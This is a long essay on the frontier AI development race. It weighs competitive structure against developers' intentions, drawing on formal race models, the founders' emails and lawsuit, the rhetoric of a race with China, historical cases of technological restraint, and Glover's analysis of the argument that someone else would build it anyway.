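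A firm in a competitive market tends to maximise profit whatever its managers believe. Political parties, which must compete for votes, are more predictable than the voters. Peasants on the edge of starvation avoid risks because a bad harvest could kill them. Satz and Ferejohn accept that all these people have beliefs and desires, but argue that many different combinations of them lead to the same conduct when there are few ways to survive. They consider rational choice theory "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained". In a separate article in *Critical Review*, Ferejohn and Satz allow that only certain kinds of choice may have a mechanism that works the same way in every context.

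Frontier AI meets this condition only in part. Chips and good researchers are scarce, and any company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep up with its competitors, whoever runs it. But a company with Anthropic's cash reserves could delay a training run by more than a month and is far from going out of business, and makers of AI companions attract plenty of users without frontier models. Competition therefore explains much of what a company does to stay at the frontier, but less of why it wants to be there.

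The way these companies are governed also means that their leaders' personalities can affect what they do. In an ordinary public company, shareholders can replace a chief executive who keeps passing up profits, so it matters less who has the job. Outside shareholders have little power to do this at Anthropic, where the founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters, or at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg does.

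The small number of frontier developers also matters. If a town has a hundred bakeries, one baker's opinions hardly affect the price of bread, but one of five or six frontier developers can change the whole race. In Polborn's model, the danger depends only on the player who most wants to win. One person's ambition could then set the pace for everyone else, who would face that pace as part of their situation.

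### Replacing the people or the situation

One way to separate structure from intention is to imagine that different people took charge of OpenAI tomorrow, with the same rivals, contracts and money. If they raced as hard as their predecessors, the situation would be enough to produce the race, although the predecessors may also have had their own reasons for racing. If the new leaders slowed down, that would show that their predecessors' aims or beliefs had made a difference.

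The result depends on who replaces the present executives. Executives from other software companies might behave much as they do, while people chosen at random from the public might not. The claim that "anyone would have done the same" is therefore incomplete until one says which people it covers.

OpenAI came close to this experiment in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman and soon replaced him with Emmett Shear, who had publicly favoured slowing AI development. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The episode is weak evidence that a slower leader could not have stayed in charge, because the board had dismissed Altman for a lack of candour rather than for going too fast, and Shear had no time to change the pace. The revolt also counts against the idea that leaders are interchangeable, because employees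 who thought so would not have threatened to resign over one man.

The founding of Anthropic is another partial replacement. People who had left OpenAI, some of them because they were worried about safety, started a company that now races against it. This is evidence that the situation pushes even worried people to hurry. But the replacement was only partial because the founders still shared one of their former colleagues' most important beliefs, that very powerful AI was coming and that it mattered who built it.

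The opposite experiment keeps the same developers and changes their situation, for instance by removing their rivals. If the developers then slow down, the rivals were causing the difference in speed. If they don't, we should look for the cause in ambition, curiosity or the need for revenue. This experiment also needs a precise description, because a company without rivals might still owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power.

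The Manhattan Project came close to being a test of whether developers continue once outside pressure is removed. Its scientists had feared a German atomic bomb, and by late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that there would not be one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but nearly all his colleagues stayed and the work continued at full speed. However, some outside pressure remained, because the war with Japan was still going on and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

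OpenAI allowed much less time for safety tests once its rivals had become stronger, which suggests that competition influenced the decision. But its technology, finances and much of its staff had changed too, and those changes may also have shortened the tests.

### Why there may be no unique share

Even perfect versions of both experiments might not show how much of the race is due to each cause. The philosopher Elliott Sober explained the difficulty in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988). Dividing an effect between causes makes sense when their separate effects add together. Suppose fertiliser makes a plant 20 cm taller whatever its genes, and a better variety grows 10 cm taller with or without fertiliser. Together they add 30 cm, two thirds of it due to the fertiliser.

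Now suppose fertiliser adds 20 cm to one variety and only 5 cm to the other. The fertiliser's contribution depends on the genes, so there is no longer one correct way to divide the total. Measuring the plants more carefully would not help, because we already know how tall each one is.

The 2013 race model of Armstrong and colleagues has the same problem. Let the number of teams, *n*, stand for the situation, and enmity, *e*, for what the people want. If no team knows anyone's capability and the maximum capability, μ, is 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − 1/(*en*), or zero if *en* is 1 or less. This gives four cases:

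| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 50% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 80% |

Going from the safest case to the most dangerous one adds 80 percentage points to the risk. If the extra teams come first, they add 60 points and the extra enmity adds 20, so the situation accounts for 75% of the increase. If the enmity comes first, it adds 50 points and the extra teams add 30, so the situation accounts for only 38%. Neither order is more correct under the model, and more information could not settle the choice.

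The thought experiments give equally awkward results. Suppose the real world has five teams and an enmity of 1. Replacing the people with milder ones lowers the risk by 20 points and removing three teams lowers it by 30, a total of 50, but doing both lowers it by 80. If the world instead starts with two teams and an enmity of 0.5, adding three teams raises the risk by 60 points and increasing the enmity to 1 raises it by 50, a total of 110, but doing both raises it by only 80.

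Gan's decomposition has the opposite pattern. Starting from the common rule, the contest alone would add 27 points of risk and the hazard externality alone would add 6, but together they add 69. Gan averages each cause's contribution over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. Doing the same for the table above would attribute 56% to the situation and 44% to enmity. This average is a reasonable convention for dividing a total, but it doesn't measure what each cause did.

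The winning team's level of safety in the four cases is 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Going from two teams to five multiplies safety by 0.4 and doubling enmity halves it, whichever change comes first, so on a scale of ratios the teams' share would be about 57%. But most people care about the chance of disaster, which this scale doesn't measure, and the pattern fails once teams are taking every precaution. Raising enmity from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts safety from 0.8 to 0.4 with five teams but has no effect with two.

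Comparing real developers would not produce a general answer either. If they all face the same rivals and the same prize, any differences in their conduct must come from something else, such as their aims and beliefs. A statistical study would attribute none of the variation to the situation, even if the situation was making every one of them race. A study of similar people in very different markets would tend to attribute most of the variation to the situation, and both studies could be correct about the groups they compared.

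### Which change would matter most

We can still work out which single change would alter the outcome most, though the answer depends on the starting point. With five teams and an enmity of 1, removing three teams lowers the chance of disaster by 30 percentage points, and halving enmity lowers it by 20. With two teams and the same enmity, halving enmity removes the 50% risk entirely.

Whether structure or intention matters more also depends on how much each one changes. Removing one of the five teams lowers the risk from 80% to 75%, and so does lowering enmity from 1 to 0.8. A treaty that reduced enmity by more than a fifth would therefore lower the risk more than a merger between two teams that left enmity unchanged. Comparing options like these is more useful than comparing "structure" with "intention".

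Gan's calibration allows a similar comparison, starting from three racing companies and a 75% chance of catastrophe:

| Single change | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One company fewer | 53% |
| An early arrival helps half as much in winning the prize | 49% |
| One company more | 81% |
| An early arrival helps twice as much | 81% |

Here, losing a rival lowers the risk by 22 points, while gaining one raises it by only 6. The increase is smaller because the companies soon reach the limit of 95% of their computing power for capability research, with the other 5% going to safety. These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies, so having fewer of them helps only by reducing the pressure to hurry. The figures also depend on the uncertain assumptions behind the 75%.

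Sometimes even the direction of an effect depends on the starting point. In the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, if each team knows only its own capability and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72% when μ is 1. When μ is 5, so that capability counts for much more than cutting corners, the same change lowers the chance from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

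### Is enmity part of the situation?

Someone who favours structural explanations could object that enmity comes entirely from the situation, not from the people. If the winner takes everything, whoever runs a company will regard a rival's success as a disaster. Both columns of the table would then describe the situation, which would explain all 80 points.

This is partly right, because enmity in the model depends on what the loser gets. Suppose that adding three teams makes everyone more hostile and raises enmity from 0.5 to 1. Adding the teams then causes the whole increase from 0% to 80%, which fully answers the question of what adding them would do. But we still can't say how much of the increase came through enmity, because the direct effect of the extra teams is 60 points at the lower enmity and 30 at the higher one.

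The objection also assumes that anyone in the same position would become equally hostile. This is the first thought experiment applied to attitudes instead of speed, and the answer is not obvious. Amodei and Hassabis compete for the same customers and perhaps the same prize, yet Amodei said at Davos that he was confident they could work things out. Evidently, competition alone does not determine how hostile rivals are to each other.

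Even if the situation produced all the enmity between rivals, that enmity would still be a cause of the danger. Dirty water may give someone an infection, but a doctor can treat the infection without repairing the pipes. Negotiators may likewise be able to build trust between rivals without changing how many there are. A merger could reduce both the enmity and the number of teams.

A change in structure can also have the same effect as a change in intention. In Gan's model, the three companies slow down if each counts all the danger that its speed adds for all three. A company might do this because its leaders care what happens to the other two, or because a law makes it pay for the risk it imposes on them. It slows by the same amount in both cases, so the slowdown alone doesn't show whether structure or intention caused it.

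Enmity may come from the situation, but people helped create that situation. They founded the competing companies, persuaded investors to fund them and told governments that there was a race to win. If enmity counts as structure because it resulted from the number of rivals, then that number could count as intention because people chose to become rivals.

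## How developers' beliefs and choices helped to make the race

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". The Tech Emails Files, an online archive, lists the email among the exhibits from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

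Altman gave no argument that AI was unstoppable, and Musk did not ask for one in his one-line reply. A month later, Altman suggested starting the new lab before publishing a letter about regulation. In December, they and several researchers announced OpenAI, a non-profit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, with no obligation to make money.

### A neutral lab that had to win

Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped that OpenAI could enter the field as a neutral group and turn the discussion towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Less than two hours later, Musk replied that OpenAI should announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. When the founders heard that DeepMind was planning counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, they raised everyone's salary by $100,000.

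In February 2016, Musk wrote that "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress." A few days earlier, he had told his colleagues that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Overestimating competitors is prudent for one company, but if every developer does it, each races against rivals it believes are stronger than they are.

In July 2017, Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, listed what the company needed to be in the business of building safe AGI. His list had the best results in the field every year, more than eight times as many chips, a much larger staff and "an overwhelming hardware advantage", but not safety research.

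All this would cost more than donors were giving, so the founders discussed a for-profit company and fell out over who would control it. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis might create one, but thought Musk's plan would let Musk do the same. They also admitted that the hope of financial return had driven their decisions. Musk left the board in February 2018 and wrote that December that "humanity’s future is in the hands of Demis". In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Some of the commercial pressure on OpenAI now therefore results from its founders' decision to compete with Google.

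OpenAI's founders saw the danger of a race. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," Brockman wrote in January 2018. OpenAI's charter, published that April, promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified, and its founders had started it because they did not trust the leading project.

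The emails are good evidence of what the founders believed, because the founders wrote them at the time and mostly to each other, though the two sides in a lawsuit chose many of the ones we can read. Musk's testimony is weaker evidence, since he gave it years later and wanted to win the case. According to Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026), he told the court that he had once asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and that Page thought this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives".

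The trial left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026 after two hours of deliberation, without ruling on their merits. The jury found that he had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026).

### Anthropic and the companies that followed

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and researchers alarmed by its pace left to found Anthropic, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Much less of their correspondence is public, so we depend on what they have said since. Dario Amodei has said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision of how to develop AI, and better to carry out your own.

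A safety-minded company can defend building frontier models by arguing that safety researchers need the most capable models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of models is at the frontier for half as long, so researchers have half the time to learn from it before a more dangerous one arrives. Anthropic's founding may have improved safety research at each level of capability while shortening the time available for it, but nobody has measured which effect was larger.

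Anthropic at first tried not to speed up the race. It had trained an early version of Claude by spring 2022 but kept it for research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The release appears to have been a response to a rival, but Anthropic also chose how to describe the competition to investors. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic was telling them that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. That claim gives investors a reason to fund a faster race.

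Others repeated the pattern. Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. Even DeepMind fits the pattern, because in 2011 its co-founder Shane Legg called AI the greatest risk of the century.

These companies sped up the race they joined. After ChatGPT appeared, Google declared a "code red" and merged its two AI laboratories. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that Google had also helped its challenger. In 2017 it published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI's founders made it less likely that one company would control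 AGI alone, which was the danger they feared most, but they did so by making Google hurry.

### How calling it a race could start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race, apart from the race itself, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. If American officials say they are in a race, they spend more and regulate less. Chinese officials see this and prepare, and their preparations seem to prove the Americans right.

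Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this effect central to their case against racing. They doubt that a lead in AI would let a country dominate the others, so they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. Their revised table gives one side's payoffs as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 1 |

The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because racing in this table is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races. A developer with any doubt that the rival will hold back should therefore still race, as long as its own choice does not affect the rival's.

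The result can change if the rival responds to your choice. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the rival holds back if you do. Holding back is then worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If *r* is the chance that the rival still holds back when you race, racing is worth 3*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + 2*r*, which is less than 2.4 whenever *r* is below 70%. Holding back is better, then, if racing would make the rival more than 10 percentage points more likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect cooperation to bring benefits of its own. If these raised the value of mutual restraint to 4, holding back would be better whenever the rival was more than 50% likely to do the same, even if your choice had no effect on the rival's.

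Arbel and Tokson dispute the idea of a prize more directly. They argue that AI, unlike the space race, has no finish line, and that leads do not last because knowledge leaks and helps rivals advance too. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it revealed little about how it had built the model. But the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Companies can also train a model on a rival's answers. Anthropic says that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

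Arbel and Tokson concede that a few countries and companies have kept their leads for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, which depend on factories and on skills that are hard to copy. For AI, the main source of a lasting lead they consider is a system that improves itself, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let others catch up. Since they wrote in May 2026, Anthropic has said that it meets its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. That makes a compounding lead more plausible, though acceleration doesn't guarantee that the leader will pull away.

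### China as an argument against rules

Companies have often used the race with China to oppose particular rules. Transformer collects examples:

- In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones.
- In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".
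- In 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the federal government's AI plan. It cited the rivalry in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

The argument can also support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to keep China from building powerful AI first, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each policy suits the business of the company that favors it. This suggests that the premise of a race has little to do with which policy a company prefers, though it doesn't prove that either company is insincere.

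The US government adopted the same language. In July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson quote the plan's opening claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance, which the White House used to justify cutting "red tape". They also quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend.

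In May 2026, the argument about competition with China delayed even a voluntary measure. President Trump was due to sign an executive order under which companies could show their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the order's drafters had explicitly ruled out any compulsory licence. About three hours before the ceremony, Trump called off the signing, saying that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg had lobbied him against the order, while Anthropic and OpenAI had favoured it. The lobbying only delayed the order, and the White House released a version of it twelve days later.

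### The case that the rivals came first

Many people reject the argument that developers' talk of a race helped to make it, because they think the talk follows from the facts. Google was ahead in 2015 regardless of what Musk thought. In 2017, Sutskever estimated that one of Google's AI groups had around 100,000 chips when OpenAI had 600. In July 2017, China's government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, before most of the American talk about a race with China. Musk sent the news to his colleagues as a possible reason to change course, and Brockman agreed. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that the rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy" by companies and states.

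The incentives to race are also real. ChatGPT's popularity gave every large technology company a reason to build a similar product, however its executives described the situation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that if AGI would bring dominance and nations can't agree to cooperate, racing is one of the few ways a nation could protect itself.

This reply is convincing about companies but weaker about states, because the American story is specifically about a race to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Ó hÉigeartaigh found in 2025 that neither China's public rhetoric nor its known investments showed it pursuing such a race. Rendall and colleagues found the same. The Wire China calls the story "powerful, yet misleading", but adds that the leading AI companies take AGI seriously enough to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in it.

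The two views are also more compatible than their supporters suggest. A company founded out of an exaggerated fear still hires researchers, buys chips and takes customers. Its rivals then face a real competitor, and they would be wrong to dismiss it just because the fear was mistaken.

### What would tell the two views apart

If talk drives the race, a change in the talk should slow it even when the reward for winning stays the same. The talk did change in September 2026, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down and Altman and Musk publicly agreed. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), Trump blamed "negative forces" for such warnings the next day and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's position even with that of Xi Jinping, China's leader.

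By early December, the companies still had not agreed to slow down. This is some evidence that the prize and the rivals drive the race more than developers' words do. The evidence is weak because the developers had said they would slow down only together, and three months is a short time for companies with multi-year contracts. Trump's answer also suggests that officials can keep describing AI as a race after the executives who promoted that idea have changed their minds.

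Comparing countries is another way to test the two views. In its latest five-year plan, China's government says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, and it has not gathered computing power into a central project. Transformer reports that Zhipu, a Chinese company that does aim for AGI, raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. So China, where there is less talk of a race to AGI, also spends less on reaching it. But Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips and less capital, which may explain both differences.

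Private documents are better evidence of what developers believe than their public statements. OpenAI's founders clearly did fear Google, but Altman's warnings about China may have been less sincere. In 2017, he sought billions of dollars in federal money for OpenAI by warning American intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

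The most useful evidence would be Chinese records of how officials there reacted to "Winning the Race", but we have only an anecdote from Samm Sacks of the think tank New America. She was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, and a Chinese participant there complained that its first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

### The Manhattan Project without Germany

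Altman's "almost definitely not" reflects a common belief that people will always build a technology if it is powerful enough. The Manhattan Project, which he wanted to imitate, is one test of this belief, because most of its scientists kept working after Germany, the rival they feared, was no longer a threat. By 1942 Germany had given up any serious attempt to build a bomb during the war, and in November 1944 an American intelligence team in Strasbourg captured papers showing how little the Germans had achieved.

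Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled why his colleagues stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, testified in 1954 that its scientists had never worked harder than in the months after Germany surrendered.

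Rotblat's account suggests that a rival may be necessary to start a project but not to continue it. Officials had also found new reasons to continue. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, testified that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after taking charge. In March 1945, James Byrnes, a senior official, warned President Roosevelt that the project had cost nearly $2 billion and would face relentless investigation if it failed.

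AI developers have similar reasons to continue, including scientific ambition and hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments. They probably would not stop just because China dropped out. But the comparison with the Manhattan Project is limited, because a government at war ran that project in secret and most of its workers did not know what they were building. AI researchers do know, and they can resign, publish open letters or ask for laws.

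### Missiles that did not have to become so accurate

Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by the radius of the circle in which half its warheads would land. For American land-based missiles, this radius fell from a mile or more around 1960 to about a hundred metres in the 1980s. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed many of the people who designed and paid for these systems, and argued in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) that this improvement was not the natural course of the technology.

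The US Air Force wanted to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, so it paid for extreme accuracy. At first the Navy needed its submarines only to threaten cities, and the office that developed its missiles resisted demands for greater accuracy. Airlines used similar guidance technology, but once it was accurate enough for ocean crossings, they cared more about cost and reliability. MacKenzie concluded that a technological trend is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because engineers and their funders work towards the improvements they expect and assume their rivals will do the same.

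AI development closely resembles this in one respect, as companies order data centres years ahead expecting larger models to be better, and the orders help to make this come true. Other directions are possible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that Chinese developers are racing instead on efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots. However, MacKenzie's case is better evidence about which way a technology develops than about whether anyone could have stopped it. Missiles did become more accurate on both sides. The very few buyers of that extra accuracy could also decide they had enough, whereas AI companies have millions of customers.

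### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, collected cases of restraint in her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. Five of them show how much the circumstances vary:

| Technology | What happened | Main difference from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists paused some experiments in 1974 and agreed on safety rules in 1975 | Few laboratories, and little money at stake yet |
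| Genetically edited babies | Nearly every country refrained, and China jailed a scientist who did not | Small profits, slow benefits and widespread disgust |
| Strep A vaccines | US regulators barred human trials for more than two decades, despite about 500,000 deaths a year from the disease | No rival gained power by going ahead |
| Nuclear power | Many countries stopped building reactors | Other sources of electricity were available |
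| Biological weapons | Most states banned them by treaty in 1972, but the Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme | Armies doubted their usefulness |

These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever is valuable. Grace finds the case of human embryo editing especially striking because countries held back without a treaty, even though the technology might have made them more competitive. The vaccine case also shows that restraint can be a mistake.

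None of the five examples combines the three things that make AI hard to restrain: an enormous commercial prize, rival great powers and progress that companies can hide. Grace was also looking for examples of restraint, so her list can't show how often people tried to hold a technology back and failed.

Biological weapons are the most worrying precedent, since the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them and cheated on a vast scale. But a biological weapons plant can pass for a vaccine factory, whereas training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips. A few companies make these chips, which use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could therefore find the data centres more easily than a secret laboratory, although they would still have to work out what the chips were doing.

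## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. Many people now use that forecast to justify developing it. In September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to proceedings on openparliament.ca, that companies build systems that scare them partly because they think "If we don't do it, somebody else will."

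Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. If we stop, others will build the same thing.
2. They will build it as fast as we would, and no more safely.
3. So stopping would change nothing, or make matters worse.
4. So we do no wrong by building it.

Replaceability is the degree to which others would do the same thing if one developer or employee did not. According to the first two steps of the argument, a replacement would build the same kind of system at least as quickly and no more carefully. If the replacement would be slower or more careful, stopping could make people safer even though someone else still builds the system.

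### Same system, same speed, same care

If a single company stopped today, others would almost certainly build the technology anyway, because several rivals already sell models of similar ability. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company can slow only its own work, so one that paused could lose years of work without making the world safer.

The prediction was much weaker when these companies began. An older forum post, *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down*, argues that their founders pursued AGI when the subject was taboo and investors had little interest in it. In 2010, DeepMind's founders could hardly have claimed that someone else was about to pursue it. OpenAI's founders could make that claim in 2015 largely because DeepMind existed, and each company that joins makes the prediction more accurate for the next.

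Whether others will go ahead also depends on governments. Krueger told the committee that the race could not continue at anything like its current pace if nobody could get enough chips and electricity. *Who Can Say No?* gives a Cold War precedent from 1987, when Washington and Moscow opened their missile sites to each other's inspectors. Bessent rules out a Chinese pause, but his own government could try to negotiate one.

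Even a determined rival may be slow to take the lead. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that if the leading developers stopped, a rival would need roughly a year to catch up. On that estimate, a complete American halt would delay the most advanced systems by about a year even if China kept going. The world might still be worse off if the new leader were less careful, but that is a separate prediction that needs its own evidence.

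One of the best critiques of the argument as it applies to individual employees comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser that had popularised it. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), it apologised for having presented too simple a view, sometimes as a partial defence of harmful jobs. An employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary. The person it hires is usually its first choice, so the next candidate would probably do the job less well. And if a job does a lot of harm, taking it can still add a lot even if half would have happened anyway.

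AI companies act as if researchers are hard to replace. OpenAI's founders, for instance, raised salaries sharply to stop DeepMind from hiring away their staff.

### What half a month is worth

Gan's model of three racing companies can be used to quantify partial replacement. In the model, the race has a 75% chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386, because 1 − *e*^(−1.386) is 0.75. Delaying the whole frontier by a month at racing speed lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3%.

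Suppose rivals would take over nearly all of one company's work, so its exit would delay the frontier by only half a month. The hazard would fall by 0.0415 to about 1.345, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 1 − *e*^(−1.345), or 73.9%.

If the catastrophe killed a tenth of the world's eight billion people, lowering its risk from 75% to 74% would save eight million lives on average, even though the company could truthfully say that catastrophe would remain likely whatever it did. In Gan's lower case, where the race carries a 25% risk, a month is worth 1.7% and the same delay lowers the risk to 24.4%, which would still save about five million lives on average. These inputs describe a scenario, so the example shows only that a nearly replaceable company can make a very large difference.

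The delay could be much longer than half a month. In Gan's model, two racing companies take 27.7 months to get through the takeoff period, compared with 18 months for three. Losing a competitor delays the others by almost ten months because they have less reason to hurry. This assumes the remaining companies don't inherit the lost competitor's chips and staff.

If a company stops and rivals inherit its computing power and researchers, the delay could shrink to nothing, or rivals could even speed up by making better use of them. How a company stops therefore matters. It could sell its computing power and let its researchers go to competitors, or keep serving customers with its existing models and move the researchers to safety work. The delay would also be close to zero if the company was far behind and the leaders learned nothing from it.

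Delay reduces risk only if safety research continues in the meantime. In Gan's model, an extra month of safety research reduces the hazard by 10.8%, but people also spend a month longer exposed to dangerous systems, which increases it by 2.6%. The net reduction is 8.3%, calculated from unrounded figures. If nobody learned anything about safety during the delay, the added exposure would make catastrophe more likely. A company that did much of the industry's safety research could therefore do harm by leaving if its research ended as well.

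### Glover and the stolen beans

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One of his examples is a scientist who thinks it would be better if nobody developed chemical weapons, but takes a job developing them because someone else would otherwise do it.

Glover first distinguishes making no difference from making a small one. Some differences look small only because the problem is large. Famine will continue whatever one donor gives, but the donation still matters to the person whose life it saves. The percentage point in the example above also looks small only beside the other 74.

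Other contributions really are too small for anyone to notice. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but all the villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, each person who adds to it is responsible for a fraction of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

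The same reasoning applies to individual researchers. Suppose the company in the example employs 2,000 equally productive researchers. Each accounts for about 11 minutes of the half month, too little for anyone to detect, and about 4,000 of the eight million lives. If a replacement would do nine tenths of a researcher's work, that researcher still accounts for about 400 lives. Real contributions are very uneven, and a few researchers may matter far more than this.

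The principle does not cover outcomes with a sharp threshold. Glover accepts that a vote makes no direct difference to who wins unless the result is close enough for one vote to decide it. If disaster happens only when someone builds a sufficiently capable system, a company that never builds one may add nothing to the danger, unless its work helps the leading developer or makes it hurry.

A scientist who really would be replaced if he refused the job is a harder case for Glover, who defends judging acts by their consequences. He doesn't think it helps to ask what would happen if everyone took such jobs. If the question includes that an equally qualified person is waiting, the answer is the same as when considering the scientist's choice alone. If it leaves out what others will do, the same reasoning could lead a state to disarm alone and be destroyed.

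Glover looks instead at the side effects of refusing. A scientist who refuses can do useful work elsewhere and can campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. A refusal on principle also makes the work a little less respectable, which may lead others to refuse. Such effects can build on themselves, as when people stop buying a currency because others have stopped.

The side effects of refusing depend heavily on who refuses. A chief executive who closed a frontier laboratory out of fear would make news worldwide. An unknown researcher's resignation usually changes little, and Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos did not start a walkout. An investor who quietly sells shares has almost no effect. Glover admits that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job.

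Bernard Williams, another philosopher, objected that this way of thinking gives too little weight to a person's own part in what happens. He argued that people lose their integrity if they treat deep moral revulsion as just one more unpleasant feeling to weigh. Glover replies that people can overrule a moral feeling without losing their integrity, and that refusing to take part may keep a person free of guilt but leave others worse off.

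*Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College, raises a different objection. Glover thinks it is unfair to stop helping push a car, because the others then have to push harder, but he sees no such unfairness in not voting. Someone who cares about fairness can reply that failing to do one's part is wrong whether or not it burdens anyone. By that standard, a company that secretly broke an agreement to slow down would wrong its rivals even if its extra speed made no difference.

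### When everyone has the same excuse

The political theorist Dennis Thompson focuses more on who is responsible for a result than on how much difference each person makes. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

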